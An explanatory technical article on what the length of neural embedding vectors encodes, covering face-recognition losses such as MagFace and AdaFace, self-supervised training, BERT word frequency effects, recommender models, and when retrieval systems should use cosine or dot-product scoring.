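
The vector grows more slowly as it gets longer. If the learning rate and the angle stayed constant, the fourth power of the length would grow by about the same amount at every step. A vector that started out very short would then need 16 times as many steps to reach a length of 2 as to reach a length of 1.

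This geometry doesn't determine which images end up with the longest vectors. Familiar images could have longer ones because the network gets many updates from images like them. But difficult images are further from their targets, so each of their updates is larger and lengthens the vector more. Training also adjusts weights that all images share, not each vector separately. Draganov and colleagues found that vectors could even get shorter under a cosine loss without weight decay, which they attribute to the shared weights.

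### MagFace: training length to follow quality

Many face recognition systems use ArcFace, a loss that compares a face with a learned centre for each person in the training set. The comparison uses only angles. ArcFace adds a fixed margin to the angle θ between a face and the correct centre. With a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), a face 40 degrees from its centre is treated as if it were 69 degrees away. This forces the network to bring faces of the same person closer together.

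In an ArcFace model, Meng and colleagues found that training faces close to their centre had both short and long vectors, while those far from it had only fairly long ones. The shortest vectors therefore belonged to easy faces. They attribute this pattern to the fixed margin. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a face that remains far from its centre keeps receiving large steps from the cosine gradient, and each step lengthens its vector.

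MagFace changes the loss so that easy faces get longer vectors than difficult ones. If *a* is the length of the feature vector, the loss for a face of person *y* is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m(a))}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m(a))}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}+\lambda\,g(a)$$

Here *s* is a fixed scale and λ sets the weight of the last term. As a vector gets longer, the margin *m*(*a*) increases, which raises the loss, while *g*(*a*) decreases, which lowers it. For an easy face, a larger margin raises the loss only slightly, so training makes the vector long. For a difficult face, the larger margin raises the loss by more than the last term lowers it, so the vector stays shorter.

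Suppose the reward term is 25/*a*, where *a* is the vector's length, and the margin adds about 0.01*a* to the loss for an easy face and 0.04*a* for a difficult one. The total is lowest at a length of 50 for the easy face and 25 for the difficult one.

Meng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each face's feature vector has a single best length, which increases as the vector gets closer to the centre for its own identity and further from the centres for other identities. The proof applies to training faces, because the loss uses their identities. For a new face, the network must produce a suitable length from the image alone.

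Their tests suggest that longer vectors usually come from clearer images. They sorted 100,000 images from IJB-C, a larger successor to IJB-A, into eight groups by vector length and averaged the faces in each group. The average face became more detailed as length increased. Images with vector lengths around 15 contained no face or a very noisy one. As length rose from 20 to 40, the faces changed from blurred, covered or turned away to sharp and frontal.

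In another test, they discarded the images with the shortest vectors and measured how often the system failed to match two photographs of the same person. On three benchmarks, discarding images by vector length reduced these errors more consistently than using six other quality measures. One of the six required running each image through the network 100 times, whereas length takes almost no extra computation.

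Length also helps to combine several photographs of one person. The usual method scales each vector to length 1 before averaging. Meng and colleagues instead averaged the original vectors, so that longer ones counted for more. At a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons, this raised the share of matching pairs that the system accepted on IJB-C from 89.26% to 90.24%. At one per 10,000, the gain was only 0.16 percentage points.

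### AdaFace: using length to set the margin

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) uses the length of the feature vector to decide which training faces to emphasize most. A clear face that the network gets wrong probably contains something it can learn. If the face is unrecognizable, the network can only guess or learn to rely on irrelevant details such as clothing.

To check whether length could tell these cases apart, Kim and colleagues compared vector length with a score based on BRISQUE, a standard program that rates how distorted an image looks. Across 1,534 training images, the correlation was 0.52 by the end of training, so a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation in the score. The team had randomly cropped, blurred or recoloured some of the images, which widened the range of quality and may have increased the correlation.

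This result is compatible with Meng and colleagues' finding that difficult faces had fairly long vectors under ArcFace. A sharp photograph of a person can still be far from that person's centre, for example because they look unusually old or young in it.

AdaFace first standardizes the length within the current batch of training images, so that 0 means average, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. A vector about three standard deviations longer than average gets a 1. The loss then replaces the correct person's cosine with cos(θ + *g*₁) − *g*₂, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ depend on this standardized length. With the setting that Kim and colleagues chose, the margins are:

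| Standardized length | *g*₁, added to the angle | *g*₂, subtracted from the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (short) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 (average) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 (long) | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Among faces with short vectors, training emphasizes those near the boundary between two people and plays down those far on the wrong side. Among faces with long vectors, it emphasizes those far on the wrong side, which risks giving a lot of weight to a clear photograph labeled with the wrong name.

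Unlike MagFace, AdaFace doesn't train length to follow quality. Kim and colleagues block the gradient through the standardized length because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by shortening vectors.

They also tried replacing length with the BRISQUE-based score or with the probability the network assigned to the correct person. On low-quality images, length scored 35.40, the BRISQUE-based score 34.55 and the probability 35.17. These differences are small, and the BRISQUE comparison is not quite fair because they computed its scores before altering the images.

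### Where length and usefulness diverge

*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of AdaFace vectors with estimates of how useful each image is for recognition. The images came from XQLFW, a benchmark that includes low-quality faces, and three separate programs estimated their usefulness. Vector length rose with estimated usefulness among low-scoring images but fell with it among high-scoring ones. Images with long vectors could therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

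All three programs gave a similar pattern, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But the programs only estimate usefulness, and Babnik and colleagues show the reversal in plots without giving its size.

They also found that an image that looks good isn't necessarily useful for matching. Discarding the images that one of the usefulness programs scored lowest reduced matching errors, but discarding those that BRISQUE rated worst increased them. The correlation of 0.52 between AdaFace's vector length and a BRISQUE-based score is therefore limited evidence that length measures usefulness.

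FunFace extends AdaFace's margin with another measure, which compares a face's similarity to its own centre with its similarity to the nearest other centre. On TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution faces, FunFace identified 73.31% of people correctly at the first attempt, compared with 72.02% in AdaFace's published results. But FunFace also used more kinds of image alteration in training. With the same alterations, AdaFace reached 72.99%, so most of the gain didn't come from the new measure.

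Yu and Wei used a more controlled method, varying one property of a face at a time. Their network produces a global feature vector for the whole face and a local one that concentrates on particular regions. The table shows how the length of each vector correlated with the strength of the change.

| Change | Global vector | Local vector |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the head by up to 45 degrees | −0.44 | 0.03 |
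| Stronger facial expression | 0.03 | −0.43 |
| More motion blur | −0.58 | −0.46 |

Both vectors got shorter with blur, but turning the head changed only the global vector's length, and expression changed only the local vector's. The lengths of two vectors from the same network can therefore reflect different properties of the same face.

*Quality-Aware Prototype Memory for Face Representation Learning* (Smirnov, Galyuk and Lukyanets, 2023) used the length of each photograph's feature vector to weight it when averaging a person's images during training. Accuracy on XQLFW rose from 89.72% to 90.35%. On RFW, which tests four ethnic groups separately, the average stayed at 94.13%, but accuracy fell for African faces (92.52% to 92.22%) and Asian faces (93.25% to 93.04%) and rose slightly for Indian and Caucasian faces. These changes are too small to establish a bias, but they show how an average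 can hide differences between groups. Weighting each face instead by how much it differs from unrecognizable ones raised the RFW average to 94.56%.

### Do familiar images have longer vectors?

A new photograph has no frequency of its own, but a network may have trained on many similar ones. Draganov and colleagues simulated this with 4,000 points clustered around four centres. They trained a small network to give points from the same cluster similar vectors. Points in dense regions tended to get longer vectors. When one cluster supplied about half of the training points, another a quarter, and so on, the more common clusters got longer vectors on average.

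They then tested two self-supervised methods on real images. SimCLR pulls together the vectors of two versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images, while SimSiam only pulls vectors together. They trained both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and measured length at the final output, where the loss is computed.

On average, vectors for new CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter than those for the CIFAR-10 training images. Vectors for images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, were considerably shorter. Training on CIFAR-100 and testing on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern, so the result can't simply be due to one dataset having clearer images.

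Draganov and colleagues also grouped the images by vector length and classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours, using only cosine similarity. Accuracy rose steadily with length. In a dataset where about 50 people had labelled each image, people agreed more about the images with longer vectors. Greater length in these networks therefore goes with greater confidence, whereas the length that entropy neurons add goes with lower confidence.

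These results don't show that familiarity alone makes vectors long. A picture of a cat facing the camera may be both common in the training set and easy to recognize. One could separate familiarity from clarity by varying how often a kind of image appears in training while keeping the images the same.

### Can length detect unfamiliar images?

Draganov and colleagues cite studies by Scott and colleagues (2021) and Kirchhof and colleagues (2022 and 2023) that suggested length as a measure of certainty, partly because unfamiliar images had shorter vectors on average. A system could flag any image with a short vector as unlike its training data, but a difference between averages doesn't guarantee that it would detect such images reliably.

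Suppose the feature vectors of familiar images have an average length of 1.0 and those of unfamiliar images 0.8, and the lengths in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. A system that flags every image with a length below 0.9 as unfamiliar would misclassify about 25% of each group. If 100 out of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it would correctly flag about 75 of them but also flag about 2,500 familiar ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right.

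Length can also change for reasons other than familiarity. A blurred photograph of a person in the training set may get a short vector, as the face studies suggest, and the system would wrongly flag it as unfamiliar. In a network that only multiplies by weights and sets negative values to zero, doubling every pixel value doubles the length of the feature vector without making the picture more familiar. Most networks also have biases and normalization layers, which make the effect less simple, but one should still check whether contrast or brightness explains a difference in length.

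Draganov and colleagues leave open what mathematical limits connect the length of an image's feature vector to how much the image differs from the training data. Without such a limit, a long vector doesn't guarantee that the image is familiar.

### Does controlling length improve training?

If long vectors turn slowly, keeping them short should speed up learning. Draganov and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 500 pairs of vectors, where longer vectors took many more steps to align. The angle between the vectors mattered much less, unless they pointed in almost opposite directions.

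They tried two remedies in real networks. Cut-initialization divides all the starting weights by a constant (3 for SimCLR and 9 for SimSiam) and relies on weight decay to keep the vectors short. GradScale multiplies each vector's gradient by its length, which cancels the factor of 1/‖**z**‖. The table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy in percent after 500 passes through the training images.

| Training images | SimCLR | SimCLR, cut | SimCLR, GradScale | SimSiam | SimSiam, cut |
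|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | failed | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 31.5 |
| Flowers102, unbalanced | 42.6 | 61.6 | 47.2 | 22.5 | 39.9 |

The gains were generally largest when some classes were much more common than others. In the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest about 130. This pattern of gains fits the simulation in which common classes got longer vectors, since the network would then learn at different speeds for different classes.

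GradScale is the better test of the theory because it changes only the gradient. It improved each of the unbalanced results by almost 5 percentage points, although it also needed a new learning-rate schedule. But it was unstable and did not work for SimSiam. Cut-initialization shrinks the weights in every layer, so its larger gains may have causes besides shorter feature vectors.

### Four quantities that one length can't all measure

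Researchers use length as a stand-in for at least four different things:

| Quantity | What it describes | Where it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | how faithfully the picture shows the scene | a sharp photograph of the back of a head is useless for recognizing a face |
| Usefulness for recognition | how well a system can match the picture with others | a slightly blurred frontal face may be more useful than a sharp profile |
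| Familiarity | how similar the picture is to the training images | a clear photograph can show an animal that the network has never seen |
| Probability of being correct | the chance that a particular decision is right | a system may confuse identical twins in excellent photographs |

In the survey *Face Image Quality Assessment*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish between fidelity, how closely an image resembles the real face, and utility, its value to a recognition system. The same image can be more useful to one system than to another.

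They also describe a "quality paradox", which arises because a quality score describes one image but recognition compares two. A profile photograph might match another profile photograph well but a frontal one badly, so no score computed from the first photograph alone can predict both results.

Length is also a single number, so if one photograph is sharper and another more familiar, it can't rank them correctly by both clarity and familiarity. To turn length into a probability, developers would have to measure how often a network is right at each length, and the result could change with a different mix of images.

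They would also have to repeat the measurement for every network, because the range of lengths differs between networks. A length of 80 put a template in the lowest group in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, but it is about twice the length of the vectors for sharp frontal faces in MagFace.

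## What is lost when only the angle between vectors is compared?

Comparing vectors only by angle discards whatever their lengths encode. This helps when length reflects irrelevant information, such as document size, but hurts when it reflects how much a word matters in a sentence or how well a document answers a question. Cosine similarity also has problems that keeping length wouldn't solve. It understates the similarity of common words in BERT, and in some recommender models its value depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

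### Two rankings from the same vectors

Suppose each vector holds the counts of the words *guitar* and *repair* in a text. The query "guitar repair" is (1, 1), a short note on mending guitars is (2, 2), and a long music catalogue is (6, 2). The catalogue ranks first by dot product with the query (8 against 4), but the note ranks first by cosine (1 against 0.89). The cosine ranking is better here, since the catalogue has the higher dot product only because it repeats *guitar*.

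Now suppose the same three vectors came from a trained network that gives longer vectors to documents with more useful information. The catalogue would then be slightly further from the topic but much more informative, and cosine similarity would ignore that advantage. The numbers are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to ignore length requires knowing what it encodes.

### Length as a word's weight in a sentence

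In *Word Rotator's Distance*, Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much vector length helps when comparing sentences. A simple method averages the word vectors in each sentence and compares the two averages by cosine. Cosine ignores the length of the averages, but longer word vectors still have more influence on their direction. When the researchers scaled every word vector to length 1 before averaging, agreement with human ratings on STS-B fell by 8 to 14 points.

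Ignoring length usually helped when comparing pairs of single words, because a word's importance in a sentence is a poor guide to which other words mean the same thing. Across three sets of word vectors and two large collections of human ratings, cosine matched the ratings better than the dot product in five of six comparisons, by up to 8 points.

An older method, word mover's distance, mixes the two kinds of information. It treats each sentence as a set of piles of earth, one per word, and finds the cheapest way to turn one set into the other. Every word has the same weight, and the cost of moving earth between two words is the ordinary distance between their vectors. If the vectors have lengths λ and λ′ and an angle θ between them, the square of that distance is

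$$2\lambda\lambda'(1-\cos\theta)+(\lambda-\lambda')^2$$

Two words with similar meanings can be far apart in Euclidean distance just because one has a longer vector. In one set of word2vec vectors, *noodle* is closer to *pho*, a Vietnamese noodle dish, than to *snack* by cosine, but its Euclidean distance to *snack* is smaller (3.39, compared with 3.52 to *pho*). The published distances imply vector lengths of about 4.2 for *pho*, 3.1 for *noodle* and 3.2 for *snack*.

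Word rotator's distance separates length from direction. Each word's weight is its length divided by the total length of the word vectors in its sentence, and the cost of moving weight between two words is 1 minus their cosine:

$$\mathrm{WRD}=\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$$

Here *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved from word *i* of the first sentence to word *j* of the second. All of the first sentence's weight has to move, and each word in the second has to receive an amount equal to its own weight.

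For example, if *the* has length 1 and *noodle* and *pho* each have length 3, the nouns get 75% of the weight when "the noodle" is compared with "the pho". The distance from *the* to itself is 0, and the cosine distance between the nouns is 0.43, so the total distance is 0.75 × 0.43, or about 0.32. With equal weights it would be about 0.22, so weighting by length makes the difference between the nouns count for more.

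The table shows the correlation with human ratings on STS-B, times 100.

| Word vectors | Average, lengths kept | Average, lengths removed | Word mover's distance | Word rotator's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 54.2 | 46.3 | 65.7 | 67.7 |
| word2vec | 72.4 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| fastText | 70.4 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 69.3 |

Word rotator's distance scored 2 to 5 points higher than word mover's distance, though the plain average scored higher than both for word2vec and fastText. Yokoi and colleagues then adjusted the vectors with methods from earlier work on sentence vectors, one of which shortens the vectors of common words. This raised the scores of word rotator's distance to between 76.0 and 77.6 and slightly lowered those of word mover's distance.

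Much of that larger gain comes from word frequency rather than the original lengths. When the researchers used the same frequency-based weights directly in word mover's distance, it scored between 73.9 and 75.4. So the evidence that the original lengths are useful is the smaller gain in the table and, more importantly, the drop when the researchers removed those lengths from the averages.

### Why do common words look less similar in BERT?

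As in Wilson and Schakel's experiment with word2vec, scaling vectors to length 1 doesn't remove all the effects of frequency in BERT. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine between BERT vectors understates how similar people think common words are. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, labeled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. *Carry*, for example, has different meanings in sentences about carrying camping gear and about sound carrying over water. For each sentence, they averaged the word's hidden states over BERT's last four layers, then computed the cosine between the two averaged vectors.

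Frequency alone explained 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among those with different meanings. With controls for the word's number of senses, part of speech and form, cosine still fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of frequency. At that rate, cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common as another.

That is enough to change many decisions. Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine exceeded 0.8. In the most frequent tenth of the pairs, 25% passed this threshold, while people judged 54% to have the same meaning.

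They attribute the effect to the wider spread of common words' vectors. For each of 39,621 words, they took the vectors of ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere that contained them all. The correlation between the sphere's radius and the word's log frequency was 0.62. They also argue geometrically that a larger sphere covers a wider range of angles, so fewer of its vectors point close to any given vector. The argument covers only two dimensions, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why a common word is less similar to itself.

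Averaging explains the second case. If all of a word's vectors have length 1, the average cosine between two of its occurrences is approximately the squared length of the mean of those vectors. In Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's measurements from BERT's sixth layer, this gives about 0.83 for *winked* and 0.49 for the much more common *once*. The hidden states of these two words are almost equally long, so their dot products would differ in the same way, and the discarded length isn't the main cause of the difference. Averaging doesn't explain why contexts with the same labelled meaning spread more widely for common words.

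Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, argue that cosine underestimates the similarity between common words because of their vectors' length. They found that common words have longer mean vectors in BERT, and argue that dividing by these larger lengths makes the cosine too small. But lengthening a vector without changing its direction increases its dot products by the same factor, so the cosine stays the same.

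Their measurement also conflicts with Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's finding that common tokens have shorter mean vectors. The difference between individual states and their mean doesn't explain the conflict, because the 2023 formula also describes the mean. The conflict may arise because the 2023 study included almost a million words, far more than there are tokens in BERT's vocabulary. BERT must split most of these words into several tokens, which tends to shorten the words' vectors.

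The proposed correction divides the cosine by a discount for each word:

$$\cos_\alpha(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}{\alpha(f_x)\,\alpha(f_y)},\qquad \alpha(f)=1+m\,(b-\log f)$$

Here *f* is the word's frequency, and the researchers fitted *m* and *b* separately for stop words and non-stop words. The discount doesn't use the vector's length, so it corrects for frequency without restoring the lost length. With their values for non-stop words, and assuming natural logarithms, the correction raises the cosine between two occurrences of a word with a frequency of one million from 0.51 to 0.55, which is above their threshold of 0.545.

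The correction roughly halved the decline of cosine with frequency. On sentence pairs not used for fitting, it raised the share of same-meaning pairs identified from 75% to 84%, but the share of positive answers that were correct fell from 64% to 61%. Lowering the threshold for every word would produce a similar trade-off, so comparing the two would show how much the frequency term adds. Zhou and colleagues had found little benefit from a linear correction. In a second dataset, with ratings from 1 to 10, adding frequency to cosine raised the explained variation in human ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

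### When the scale of each dimension is arbitrary

In some models, training doesn't determine the cosine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying one entry of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same entry of every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two items.

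Suppose the vector for a user is (3, 2) and the vectors for two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 5 and 1. The table shows two ways to rescale the vectors without changing these scores.

| User | First film | Second film | Scores | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and 1 | 0 |
| (3, 20) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 5 and 1 | 0.98 |
| (30, 2) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 5 and 1 | −0.98 |

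The same model can therefore make the films look unrelated, almost identical or almost opposite. The dot product between the films also changes (0, 0.99 and −0.99), so keeping the vectors' lengths doesn't solve the problem. Only the scores between users and items stay the same.

The problem depends on the type of regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers small during training. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, the scale of each dimension is arbitrary. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable choices of scale produced very different cosines between items. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

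They proved this only for linear models, and expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. SGNS has the same freedom in principle, because its training objective contains only dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Rescaling the word vectors does not affect the transformed length that Oyama and colleagues relate to information gain, because the matrix *G* changes in the opposite way.

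Steck and colleagues suggest training with cosine from the start, or comparing items by the model's predictions instead of their vectors. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts their result but blames the practice of training with dot products and then scoring by cosine.

### Normalizing the query, the document or both

A search system usually normalizes both vectors (cosine) or neither (dot product). Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, also tested the two options in between. QNorm scales only the query to length 1, and DNorm scales only the document. For the guitar query, the four scores are:

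| Score | Length it keeps | Short note | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | neither | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| DNorm | query | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| QNorm | document | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Dot product | both | 4 | 8 |

The query vector's length multiplies every document's score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. With fixed vectors, DNorm therefore ranks documents as cosine does, and QNorm as the dot product does. But the vectors differ depending on which score is used in training. The loss is a softmax over one relevant document and several irrelevant ones, so a longer query vector acts like a lower temperature.

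Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned two BERT-based search networks, Contriever and RetroMAE, on about 82,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of questions with relevant passages. They tested both networks on similar questions and on three kinds of unfamiliar task. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Network and test | Cosine | Dot product | QNorm | DNorm |
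|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, similar questions | 57.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Contriever, BEIR (14 varied datasets) | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT (needs reasoning) | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Contriever, questions needing several documents | 51.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| RetroMAE, similar questions | 56.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
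| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| RetroMAE, questions needing several documents | 50.7 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 55.5 |

On the unfamiliar tasks, every score that kept some length information beat cosine. The improvement also appeared in a system that answers questions from the documents it finds. With Contriever as the search network, the system answered 40.2% of TriviaQA test questions correctly with QNorm and 32.3% with cosine.

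However, these results depend on the loss scale, a fixed number that multiplies every score during training. With cosine, this scale limits how confident the network can be, as the fixed vector length did in Ranjan and colleagues' face networks. The other scores can also increase with vector length. Feng and Watanabe set the scale to 20, which gave cosine its best result on similar questions. With a scale of 40, Contriever's cosine version did much better on unfamiliar tasks. QNorm's lead over cosine fell from 3.7 to 0.9 points on BEIR, from 6.8 to 0.4 on questions needing several documents, and from 5.9 to 3.0 on BRIGHT. The headline gain of 72% on BRIGHT was measured at a scale that is poor for cosine. With each method at its best scale, the gain is about 37%.

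The researchers trained networks with one score and tested them with another to separate the effects of length on training and ranking. A Contriever network trained with QNorm scored 33.4 when the test used the length of document vectors and 27.3 when it didn't, so that length was useful for ranking. Networks trained with DNorm beat those trained with cosine by 1.6 to 3.3 points even when both were tested with cosine. The length of query vectors can therefore improve the directions a network learns, although it never affects a ranking.

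Keeping the length of document vectors greatly lowered the scores of a network that started from a general language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After training on about 503,000 examples, it scored 13.4 on BEIR with the dot product and 21.1 with QNorm, which both keep that length, compared with 44.8 for cosine and 45.3 for DNorm, which discard it. With randomly initialized networks, cosine was best on most tests. A network apparently needs suitable earlier training before it can learn to make the length of document vectors useful.

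Feng and Watanabe propose choosing between QNorm and DNorm before training by measuring how sensitive the loss is to different changes in the vectors and picking the option for which this sensitivity is more even. The prediction was right for all three networks, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and for Contriever the values for the two options were almost equal (3.83 and 3.84 on a logarithmic scale).

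They also let networks learn how far to normalize each side, starting at 0.5, halfway between the dot product and cosine. The learned settings ended between about 0.499 and 0.503, so the good results of this version are evidence for dividing by the square root of each length, not for letting a network learn the right amount.

### Do the two inputs have interchangeable roles?

According to Feng and Watanabe, cosine suits tasks in which the two inputs have interchangeable roles, and keeping the length of one vector suits other tasks. Sentence similarity is the clearest example of a task with interchangeable inputs, because swapping the sentences shouldn't change the answer. For two vectors with lengths 2 and 5 and a cosine of 0.8, normalizing only the first gives a score of 4, but swapping them changes the score to 1.6.

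The researchers call a task symmetric if its training and testing, taken together, treat the inputs as interchangeable. They tested this rule on five tasks besides search.

| Task | Symmetric? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | yes | cosine and dot product about equal; normalizing one side lowered the correlation with ratings by about 0.4 |
| Matching images and captions | yes | cosine best |
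| Filling gaps in knowledge graphs | yes | cosine best in 14 of 16 settings, Euclidean distance in the other two |
| Classifying images from a few examples | no | DNorm best in 6 of 7 settings, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 69.0% for cosine |
| Recommending films | no | keeping some length beat cosine in 6 of 8 settings and tied in the others |

These results support the advice against normalizing only one side in a symmetric task, but they don't explain why cosine should beat the dot product there, since the dot product is also symmetric. For sentence similarity, the dot product scored 0.784 and cosine 0.788 with Contriever, and they scored 0.750 and 0.749 with RetroMAE.

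The definition of "symmetric" is also flexible. A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" isn't symmetric, but filling gaps in knowledge graphs counts as symmetric because the usual test averages the results of guessing the first item and guessing the second. For images and captions, the researchers argue that a loss running in both directions leaves the vectors of correct and incorrect matches about equally long. That held for a ready-made network, but in their own training runs with such a loss, the image vectors of correct and incorrect matches differed in length by 0.55 and 0.65 standard deviations.

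### Restoring length without retraining

Kaushik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Representations via Hyperbolic Geometry*, used vector length in training, but the scoring formula discarded it. They trained a small network to compress text vectors from 4,096 entries to as few as 32. Their training loss used distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A vector's length determines how far from the centre it lies. Two vectors with the same direction and lengths of 1 and 3 have a cosine of 1, but the hyperbolic distance between them is 2.

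The compressed vectors did well at classification and clustering but scored lower than the full vectors on two of three search datasets. On SciFact, the score fell from 77.9 to 55.7. The standard test ranks documents by cosine. When Kaushik and colleagues ranked them by hyperbolic distance instead, without retraining, results improved on all three datasets.

This supports using the same measure for training and scoring. It is weaker evidence that length carries useful information, because the new formula also treats angles differently. Shuffling the lengths among the document vectors while keeping their directions would help separate the two effects.

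### When to keep length and when to drop it

If developers trained a network with dot products, dropping length changes the quantity that training optimized, so they should keep length unless cosine works better in a test. If they trained it with cosine, ranking by dot product adds a factor that was not part of the loss. Length can still carry information in that case, since vectors also grow during training with a cosine loss, but it is safer to use length as a separate sign of reliability.

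Whether to keep vector length also depends on whether it relates to the task. In search, one can check this before fine-tuning by measuring the difference in vector length between relevant and irrelevant documents. Feng and Watanabe found that, across datasets, this difference correlated with the gain from QNorm at 0.57 for Contriever and 0.68 for RetroMAE. If vector length instead follows document size or the number of tokens in a word, it is better to drop it.

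Keeping length is most clearly worthwhile when a system combines several vectors into one, as in the sentence averages, because scaling them all to length 1 first gives *the* as much influence as *guitar*. Cosine is usually the better default for comparing two single words. When the two inputs have different roles, as in search, it makes sense to test normalizing both, neither, or either one alone, with the loss scale tuned separately for each option.
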